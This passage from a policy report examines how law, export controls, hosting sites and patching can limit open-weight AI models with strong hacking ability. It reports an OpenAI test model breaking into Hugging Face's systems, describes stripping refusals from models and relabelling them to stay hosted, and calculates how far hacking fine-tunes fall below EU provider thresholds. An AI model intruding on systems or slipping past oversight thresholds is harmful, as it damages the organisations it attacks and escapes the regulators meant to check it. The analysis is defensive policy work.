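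The exemption applies the lightest scrutiny to the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Its supporters' reason is that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on one frontier model, as argued in an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August. That is a reason to allow open releases, but a developer can still test a model before releasing it. An article in Tech Policy Press takes this position, calling a ban on open models a "terrible idea" but rejecting the idea that they should therefore be exempt from duties to reduce risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would make safety testing mandatory for every model, Chinese or American.

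On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of each model's capabilities, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year.

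None of this covers the team in the test case. Z.AI is not an American developer and did not sign the accord, and the five people on the team don't run a frontier company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even among large developers, a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if some decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Earlier voluntary promises also left gaps. Twenty companies have joined the safety commitments first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found only twelve companies with published safety policies. Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, made the commitments in Seoul but was not among the twelve.

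### State laws and the $500 million line

Three American states have gone further and imposed legal duties. California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the same revenue figure for New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

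| State law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 |

Although revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford auditors, it doesn't reliably show who can publish a dangerous model. The five people earn nothing, so they would escape the heaviest duties even if they had built the best hacking model in the world. The threshold may also miss Z.AI, the company whose model they started from. Its share prospectus reported revenue of 312 million yuan for 2024, or about $43 million. The company has grown since, but it would need more than eleven times its 2024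 revenue to cross the threshold.

California's compute test is less clear. The law counts the computing used for the original training and for fine-tuning together, so someone who modifies a model already above 10^26 operations might arguably become a "frontier developer" too. Small frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release the model. But this matters only for very large base models, and GLM-5.3's base may well be too small.

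Removing the revenue threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A state would then require safety frameworks from students and security researchers who modify models for harmless purposes, while anyone planning to release a hacking model could still post it anonymously. The thresholds make more sense for regulating the companies that build the strongest base models, provided they cover those companies.

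### How far a small training run falls below Europe's threshold

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, including a foreign company that uploads the model's weights to a public site. The provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence can skip some of the documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.

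Providers of systemic-risk models have much heavier duties. They must test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess, among other risks, whether a model could enable large-scale cyberattacks, including by lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers. This assessment is close to the threat modelling and testing a reviewer would want before an open release.

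Whether the five people have any of these obligations depends on when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold, under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

A common rule of thumb puts numbers on this:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

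Z.AI has published less about GLM-5.3 than about the original GLM-5, so GLM-5 can stand in for it. GLM-5 has about 40 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token), and its first stage of training used 27 trillion tokens, so that stage took about 6.5 × 10^24 operations. A third of that is about 2.2 × 10^24.

Training on 100 million tokens of security material would take the team about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, about 90,000 times below the threshold for counting as a provider. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to generate its own practice attempts, but a million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would still take only about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, more than 100 times below the threshold.

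Because the threshold is a fraction of the computing used to train the original model, the larger that model is, the more others can modify it without acquiring any duties. The Commission had a sensible reason for setting the threshold high, since thousands of people make small, harmless changes to open models and few could handle a provider's paperwork. But a rule based on the amount of change can't distinguish a model tuned for medical notes from one tuned for exploits.

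The starting model may also fall below the 10^25 threshold. GLM-5's first stage of training did, though later stages count too and might have pushed the total above it. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, and GLM-5.3's test results would be an obvious reason to consider it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So in the test case, the EU's best opportunity to act is when Z.AI publishes GLM-5.3, before the team has downloaded anything.

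### What China and Britain require

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, and their providers must register details of their algorithms. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public falls outside these rules. They cover Z.AI's own chatbot, but they don't require a separate licence to upload weights that people abroad will download. They also deal largely with the content a service may produce, which has little to do with whether a model can write an exploit.

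Other Chinese laws come closer to covering the test case. Rules from 2021 on software flaws prohibit publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security, and the criminal law punishes people who supply programs made specifically for breaking into computers. If the five people lived in China, prosecutors could try to charge them under these provisions. Z.AI would be much harder to prosecute, because it built GLM-5.3 for programming and many other tasks.

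Britain relies mainly on testing, and no British AI statute requires the team or Z.AI to submit a model. UK AISI can examine a model before release if the developer allows it, as happened with Kimi K3, and can publish what it finds, but it has no power to stop the release.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending someone to use it for unauthorised access, or believing that someone is likely to. An article includes any program or data held in electronic form, so a file of model weights seems to qualify. The maximum sentence is two years. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the distribution of tools designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, when the distributor intends them to be used that way.

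American law is weaker at this stage. In June, Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and the main federal statute also focuses on the intrusion and the damage. To convict the five people for posting a model, prosecutors would usually have to show that the five had conspired with an attacker or meant to help one.

All these offences depend on purpose or state of mind. The team could say that it built the model for authorised penetration testers, and this might be true. The makers of a narrow cyber model are at least easier to prosecute than those of a general one, because they adapted it for hacking on purpose. Rather perversely, a clumsy model sold as a criminal tool may be illegal while a general model that hacks far better is not.

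Prosecution also comes late, because police first have to notice the model, identify people who may have posted it anonymously, and often persuade another country to extradite them. A conviction may deter other teams, but copies of the model will still be in circulation.

### Where export controls could still work

Export controls are poorly suited to open weights because American rules have long excluded information that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on certain closed model weights for the first time but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule that May. Even under the old rule, the five people would not have needed a licence to post their model.

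A control on American exports can't stop Z.AI either, because its weights come from China. It also doesn't affect misuse within the United States. An article in Just Security makes this point and adds that controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from Truth on the Market (2026), urges governments to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims.

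Khawam disagrees in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning points that many people have to pass through and a government can watch. The test case helps identify which points qualify.

| Possible chokepoint | Effect on the base model | Effect on the five people |
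|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Could slow or shrink the original training | Very little, since they need few chips for a short time |
| Closed weights before release | Could prevent transfer or theft | None if they start from an open model |
| Companies that rent out computing | Could detect a very large training run | A small run looks like ordinary business |
| Publication of the weights | Could delay or prevent release | Decides whether they have a strong model to start from |

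Chips are the most promising of these chokepoints for slowing rivals, but only temporarily. Another article on Just Security argues that export controls may provide some time but fail against openly released models and the communities that fine-tune them. It also warns that shutting down open development in America would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The last chokepoint would affect the test case most, but it is outside American jurisdiction when the developer is Chinese.

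Even the June order against Anthropic, which dealt with a closed model, stretched the usual idea of an export. Foreign customers sent requests to Anthropic's service and received answers, but no weights left the country. Lawyers have questioned whether answering those requests counts as exporting the model. The legal answer decides whether a government can quickly restrict a closed model, but it doesn't affect a copy that someone already has on a laptop.

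### Pressure on hosting companies

If a government can't regulate a foreign developer, it may try to regulate the companies that distribute the model. A Lawfare essay describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models.

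Laws on hosting should distinguish between companies that store model weights for others to download and companies that run the models and sell the output. A company that runs a model can monitor its customers, so requiring it to do so would restore some of the control that the developer gave up. Truth on the Market also considers firms that provide access to models well placed to deal with misuse. Very large models are hard to run at home, so this requirement could affect many people who want to misuse them.

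A site that only stores files can remove the team's model when somebody reports it, but it can't easily tell a dangerous model from a harmless one by looking at the file. A law that made the site liable for every bad outcome would encourage it to remove useful security models too. If one country imposes strict rules, the team can upload the model to a site in another country or share it directly between users' computers.

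### Free speech and licences for weights

A government could require a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a capable model. In the United States, this raises the objection that the state would be deciding in advance what people may say. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

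American courts faced a similar dispute over encryption software in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, even when a researcher only wanted to publish the code. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that these rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final ruling. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

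People who want to license weights can reply that a programmer can read source code and learn from it, while nobody can read billions of numbers, so a file of weights is closer to a machine than to an argument. The objection to licensing still has some force, because researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them. If courts followed the DVD case, they might accept a rule aimed narrowly at hacking ability and reject one aimed at open models in general.

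How the government runs a licensing system could matter as much as whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing body must decide quickly and that an applicant must get a prompt ruling from a judge. The censor, not the applicant, must go to court and prove that a work is unprotected. The current federal scheme would be a poor starting point for a mandatory licence. Its 30-day limit is reasonably short, but the test is classified and the framework is unpublished, so a developer who failed the test would have trouble showing a judge that the government was wrong.

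A licensing requirement would also do little about the five-person team unless they applied for a licence. It could make them easier to prosecute, because the offence would be publishing without permission, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the team believed about its users. But every student who shares a modified model would need a licence too, so a legislature would have to limit the requirement to models that score above some level in hacking tests. Someone would have to test small models to apply that limit.

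### One permissive country is enough

The June order shows how little one country can achieve alone. According to an essay in Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after Washington restricted Anthropic's models. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), from Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that such restrictions are hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos 5, so the restriction still denied attackers some capability. But by November, people anywhere could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the British ranges.

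A country that has the leading models can therefore delay the spread of a capability by restricting it, but only until someone elsewhere catches up and publishes. A restriction in a country that trails the leaders achieves almost nothing, because attackers will download the better foreign model. For the same reason, banning the team's model in France would have little effect if one of the five people could post it from a country without such a ban.

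Governments often use this as a reason to do nothing. The Lawfare essay on GLM-5.2 criticises the assumption that regulating AI at home is too risky for America because China won't do the same. It also disputes that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models. China has reason to worry about powerful hacking tools, since its own hospitals and power companies use software with flaws. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* discusses a Strategic Foresight Group report, which found that policymakers in very different political systems named the same four dangers. The first was cyber escalation, including AI attacks on critical infrastructure.

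States that share a worry about these models won't necessarily agree to limit them, and some may value a good hacking model as a weapon. But they could agree on what companies may publish while keeping their own private models. That would be a much smaller concession than giving those models up, and it would be easier to check, because anyone can see that a company has posted its weights, while a secret training run is hard to detect.

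To cover the test case, an agreement would first need a common measure of hacking ability, because compute and revenue thresholds miss too many models that have it. Britain and the United States have tested Kimi K3 together, so states can share tests, though China may not accept results from two rival governments. Developers of the strongest base models would have to show, before publishing them, what the models could do after further fine-tuning. States would also have to decide what happens when a model fails the tests, and whether its developer may publish it once an equally capable model is available.

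The agreement would also need rules for hosting companies and modified models. States could promise to act on each other's warnings about a dangerous file and to help investigate the people who posted it. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, already commits its members to punish the deliberate distribution of hacking tools and to cooperate in investigations. Its members include the United States, Britain and many other European countries, but not China.

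Countries that stay outside the agreement are the hardest gap to close. A developer could move to one of them, or a member state could quietly encourage a release there. Small countries may also see little reason to take on the burden of enforcement if the leading models remain under American and Chinese control. Offering their hospitals and utilities early access to defensive models would give these countries something in return and reduce the damage when a dangerous model does spread.

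British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could help with the test case if they took place before a developer published its model's weights and included fine-tuning the model. The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China are members. But if the G20 reaches a deal in late 2027 and open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, open models will already have the hacking skills of today's best closed models.

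## Limiting harm once the weights are public

Suppose a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro has been online for a month and thousands of people have copies. An international agreement in 2027 won't change what those copies can do, but people can still make the model harder to find, obstruct the other steps of an attack, fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit, and help victims recover. Fixing those weaknesses deserves most of the effort because it works against every attacker, whichever model they use.

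### What hosting sites remove

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces Hugging Face's rules, which prohibit content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove such content or suspend the account that posted it. According to ConductAtlas, the policy in force in October 2026 dated from April 2025, long before any open model completed a simulated attack on a British cyber range.

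The site also has milder options. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* mentions showing a model less prominently and asking its owner to control who downloads it or to make it private. Any user can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion, which could draw more attention to a dangerous model.

Enforcement has been uneven. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for attacks. Similar models stayed up, including others from the same account, and the company did not answer questions about why.

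Part of the difficulty is that the policy depends on what a model is for. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that the person who did it wanted people to attack anyone, and the developer of one widely used removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool just makes a model answer questions. A maker might also keep the same file online by deleting the word "offensive" from its description. A site could avoid this problem by testing what altered versions of the strongest models can do. This seems feasible, since Hugging Face lists only about 40 versions of GLM-5.3, most of them just compressed.

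GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, is more permissive. It allows people to post exploits and malicious software for research, on the grounds that publication helps the security community. It may restrict access to material that attackers are using in a very widespread campaign, usually by temporarily requiring a login. If Hugging Face removes a model, the person who posted it may therefore still be able to use GitHub to publish the software that connects the model to hacking tools.

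An example from image models gives some idea of how well removal works. In 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media later found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. If few others reappeared elsewhere, the deletion made most of these models much harder to get. But an attacker needs only one good model, and a single surviving copy can supply everyone who looks for it.

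Taking down a version of a model whose safeguards have been removed is most likely to stop casual users. They may not know where else to look, and a file from an unfamiliar source could be a different model or contain malicious software. A determined criminal can check the file or, as the security researcher Alan Woodward pointed out to Stokel-Walker, remove the safeguards from the original model without help. Taking down the original would make that harder, but it would also take the model away from defenders, and most of the people who want it for attacks may already have a copy.

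### Obstructing the rest of the attack

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that finding targets, delivering an exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources. Email providers can block the messages that carry an attack, and companies that rent out servers can close attackers' accounts. Companies that rent out access to models could do the same if they watched for abuse.

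Banks can intervene even after a break-in has succeeded. Anthropic describes a fraud in which the attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the resulting $1.5 million transfer. Stronger payment checks can therefore reduce losses even when attackers have better models, but they don't stop people who only want to cause damage.

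### Closing the patch gap

Defenders will benefit most from the time before open models catch up if they spend it on changes that will still help afterwards. Faster updates are one example, because attackers now need much less time to exploit the patch gap. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Xiao and colleagues studied 18 Firefox fixes and found a median of 19 days between a fix becoming public and its release to users. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in under an hour and had eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla has since moved Firefox's smaller updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Chrome now also updates every week.

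Weekly updates may still be too slow. If fixes become public at random times and go out in the next weekly release, they wait 3.5 days on average, and about 70 percent wait longer than the 48 hours that Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 for each attack. The six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 compromised came out in less than six weeks, so frequent releases evidently weren't enough to stop it.

Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would deny attackers the head start they now get from reading the repaired code. The drawback for open-source projects is that outside programmers can't check a fix before it ships. Ament and colleagues also suggest moving fixes from test versions to the main release sooner, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

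Keeping a security fix secret until its release doesn't protect people who are slow to install it. Once the update is out, attackers can compare the old and new programs to find the flaw, even without the source code, as Anthropic's tests on Windows showed. Xiao and colleagues looked at Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that they think is probably among the faster ways to distribute updates. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organisation's computers, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11.

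Administrators who can't install every patch immediately often start with the flaws that the vendor rates as likely to be exploited. Those ratings may now be misleading. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and turned at least one into a full exploit. Administrators would do better to start with machines that outsiders can reach and those whose failure would do the most harm.

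Some equipment can't be updated every week. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may accept updates only from its manufacturer, or only during planned maintenance. The owner can disconnect such a machine from the internet and allow it to communicate only with the few computers that need it. Other basic measures include closing unused accounts, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and restricting what each employee's account can do. An organisation can take these measures without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, so it can start before it has access to any advanced model. They aren't sufficient, since Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes got past similar protections in a simulated company. They did, however, stop the real agent that UT Austin described.

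Software companies can also prevent whole categories of flaws. Many exploits depend on a program reading or writing parts of memory that it shouldn't touch, and languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to such languages. Few companies could rewrite a large program in five months, so they would do better to start with the parts that handle files and messages from untrusted sources.

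### More flaws than people can repair

All of this depends on somebody having written a fix. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models, fixes lag far behind discoveries. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November 2026 and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, only about 4 percent of the reported flaws had been fixed.

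Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for repairs on its own dashboard.

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That brings the share of flaws fixed to about 12 percent. Anthropic cautions that users may not have installed those fixes.

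The two counts also differ on recent progress. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more flaws marked as fixed since September. But Anthropic's count of patched flaws had risen by 208 from its early September total of 421, which Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even at this faster pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong, but new ones keep arriving.

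Checking the reports is a large part of the problem. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its "human capacity" to confirm findings limits how many it can handle. It has sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the usual outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. This gets warnings out sooner but leaves the maintainers to work out which are real.

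Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Severity ratings don't help much with sorting the reports. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Anthropic's model rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Because so many reports were coming in, curl has since late October accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, at a time when researchers are advising more secrecy.

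AI can also write fixes, but not yet reliably for the hardest flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six complex, serious flaws. The models seldom repaired a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked one route to the flaw and left others open. A partial fix can be worse than none if it shows attackers where to look and leads users to think they are safe. The researchers chose difficult cases, so simpler repairs may go better, but skilled engineers still need to check the results.

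Well-staffed companies have coped much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). In May, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Many volunteer projects can't do this.

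So far there is little sign that attackers are exploiting the backlog. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has an interest in questioning a rival source, but its finding is reassuring about published flaws. It can't cover unpublished flaws, which other people can find independently. VulnCheck treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence that they do, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. Better evidence comes from Garrity, who found 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them. An attacker with a capable open model could also find some of the unpublished flaws independently.

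Paying people to check and repair flaws would therefore probably do more good than paying for another large search. A developer about to publish a strong model could fund this work for the software its own tests showed to be vulnerable and measure success by the number of users protected.

### Recovery and the models defenders need

Some attacks will succeed anyway. An organisation can recover much faster if it keeps backups that attackers can't reach from its network and has practised restoring them. But backups don't undo the theft of data or passwords. After a theft, investigators have to work out where the attacker went and which accounts to secure, and an AI model can help them do it quickly.

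In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems by a model that OpenAI was testing (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026)). The investigators first sent records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the attack and identify the affected passwords and keys in hours, where such work would usually take days.

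In comments quoted by SC Media, Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run privately before an incident. Running the model privately also keeps stolen passwords and the attacker's files inside the organisation. Vetted access to a closed model might prevent refusals, but defenders would still have to send this data outside the organisation.

The case is a limited argument for open release. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open release because its business depends on sharing models. Its investigators also needed a model that could read and explain attack records, which is less dangerous than one that can write new exploits. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this, so the case doesn't show that defenders need open weights for every stronger model.

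In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that most organisations used to be protected because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on a few valuable targets. AI agents can try thousands of targets cheaply, so attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. Safeguards on models can't prevent this, they say, so defenders need agents they can use to attack their own systems first and learn which flaws an intruder would actually use.

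Events since February have supported the first part of the argument. The best CyberGym result Zhuo and colleagues listed was 28.9 percent, and six months later GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent. Their proposed defence could also help with the repair backlog. A maintainer with 45 reports would save a lot of time if an agent could establish which flaws are exploitable, whereas an agent that only finds more flaws would lengthen the backlog.

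Zhuo and colleagues want to confine such agents to cyber ranges with independent audits rather than publish them, and to pass what the agents learn to others built only for defence. That separation may not work. When Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, most of the hacking skill remained, so an agent that understands flaws well enough to repair them may also be able to exploit them. Someone could also steal the original agent. Even so, confining it gives defenders a chance to benefit before attackers get a copy.

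The Next Web reported a disagreement over open release between Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI. Delangue said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called this overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

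Delangue has a point, since defenders can copy a good detection method or a fix as easily as attackers can copy an exploit. But a hospital has to test the fix on its own equipment and find time to install it, and the repair backlog supports Papadatos on this. Their disagreement matters most before a release, because afterwards attackers have the model whatever defenders do, and defenders gain nothing by refusing to use it.

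### What to monitor after release

Before publishing the weights, the developer should decide what evidence would lead it to reassess the model and who will look for that evidence. Otherwise it may find reasons to dismiss bad news about its own product. The table lists some possible signals and responses.

| Signal | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned version scores well above the original on hacking tests | The developer may have underestimated what others could make of the model | New assessment |
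| Better supporting software lets the model complete a cyber range it used to fail | The original tests understated its ability | New assessment |
| Investigators link the model to a successful attack | An obstacle in the threat profile may no longer hold | New assessment |
| Attacks on newly repaired flaws start sooner | Users have less time to update | New assessment if the change lasts and affects several products |
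| A much smaller version keeps most of the hacking skill | More people can run it privately | New assessment |
| Another developer publishes a stronger open model | The baseline has changed | Update the estimate of added risk and test the new model |
| Serious flaws go unrepaired for longer | Preparation is falling behind | More help for maintainers, and a new assessment if the release depended on those repairs |
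| Downloads rise | More people are interested, for whatever reason | Keep watching |

Downloads are easy to count but are weak evidence of misuse, because the total includes both researchers and criminals without distinguishing them. A documented attack is much stronger evidence. A single case may justify a new assessment if the attacker did something the developer had thought impossible, even though one case doesn't show how common such attacks are.

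The time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw is harder to interpret, because one very fast attack could be the work of an expert who never used the model. Monitors should compare many flaws over several months and check how quickly users installed the fixes. If attacks used to begin after 30 days and now begin after five, users who update within two days are still protected, but those who take two weeks no longer are.

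Most private use leaves no trace, so the developer should also set a date for another assessment even if it sees nothing alarming. Three months would be reasonable while open models are improving this quickly. Although the weights can't be recalled, a new assessment can give the developer grounds to warn software makers, ask hosting sites to remove a particular altered version, and withhold the weights of the next model.
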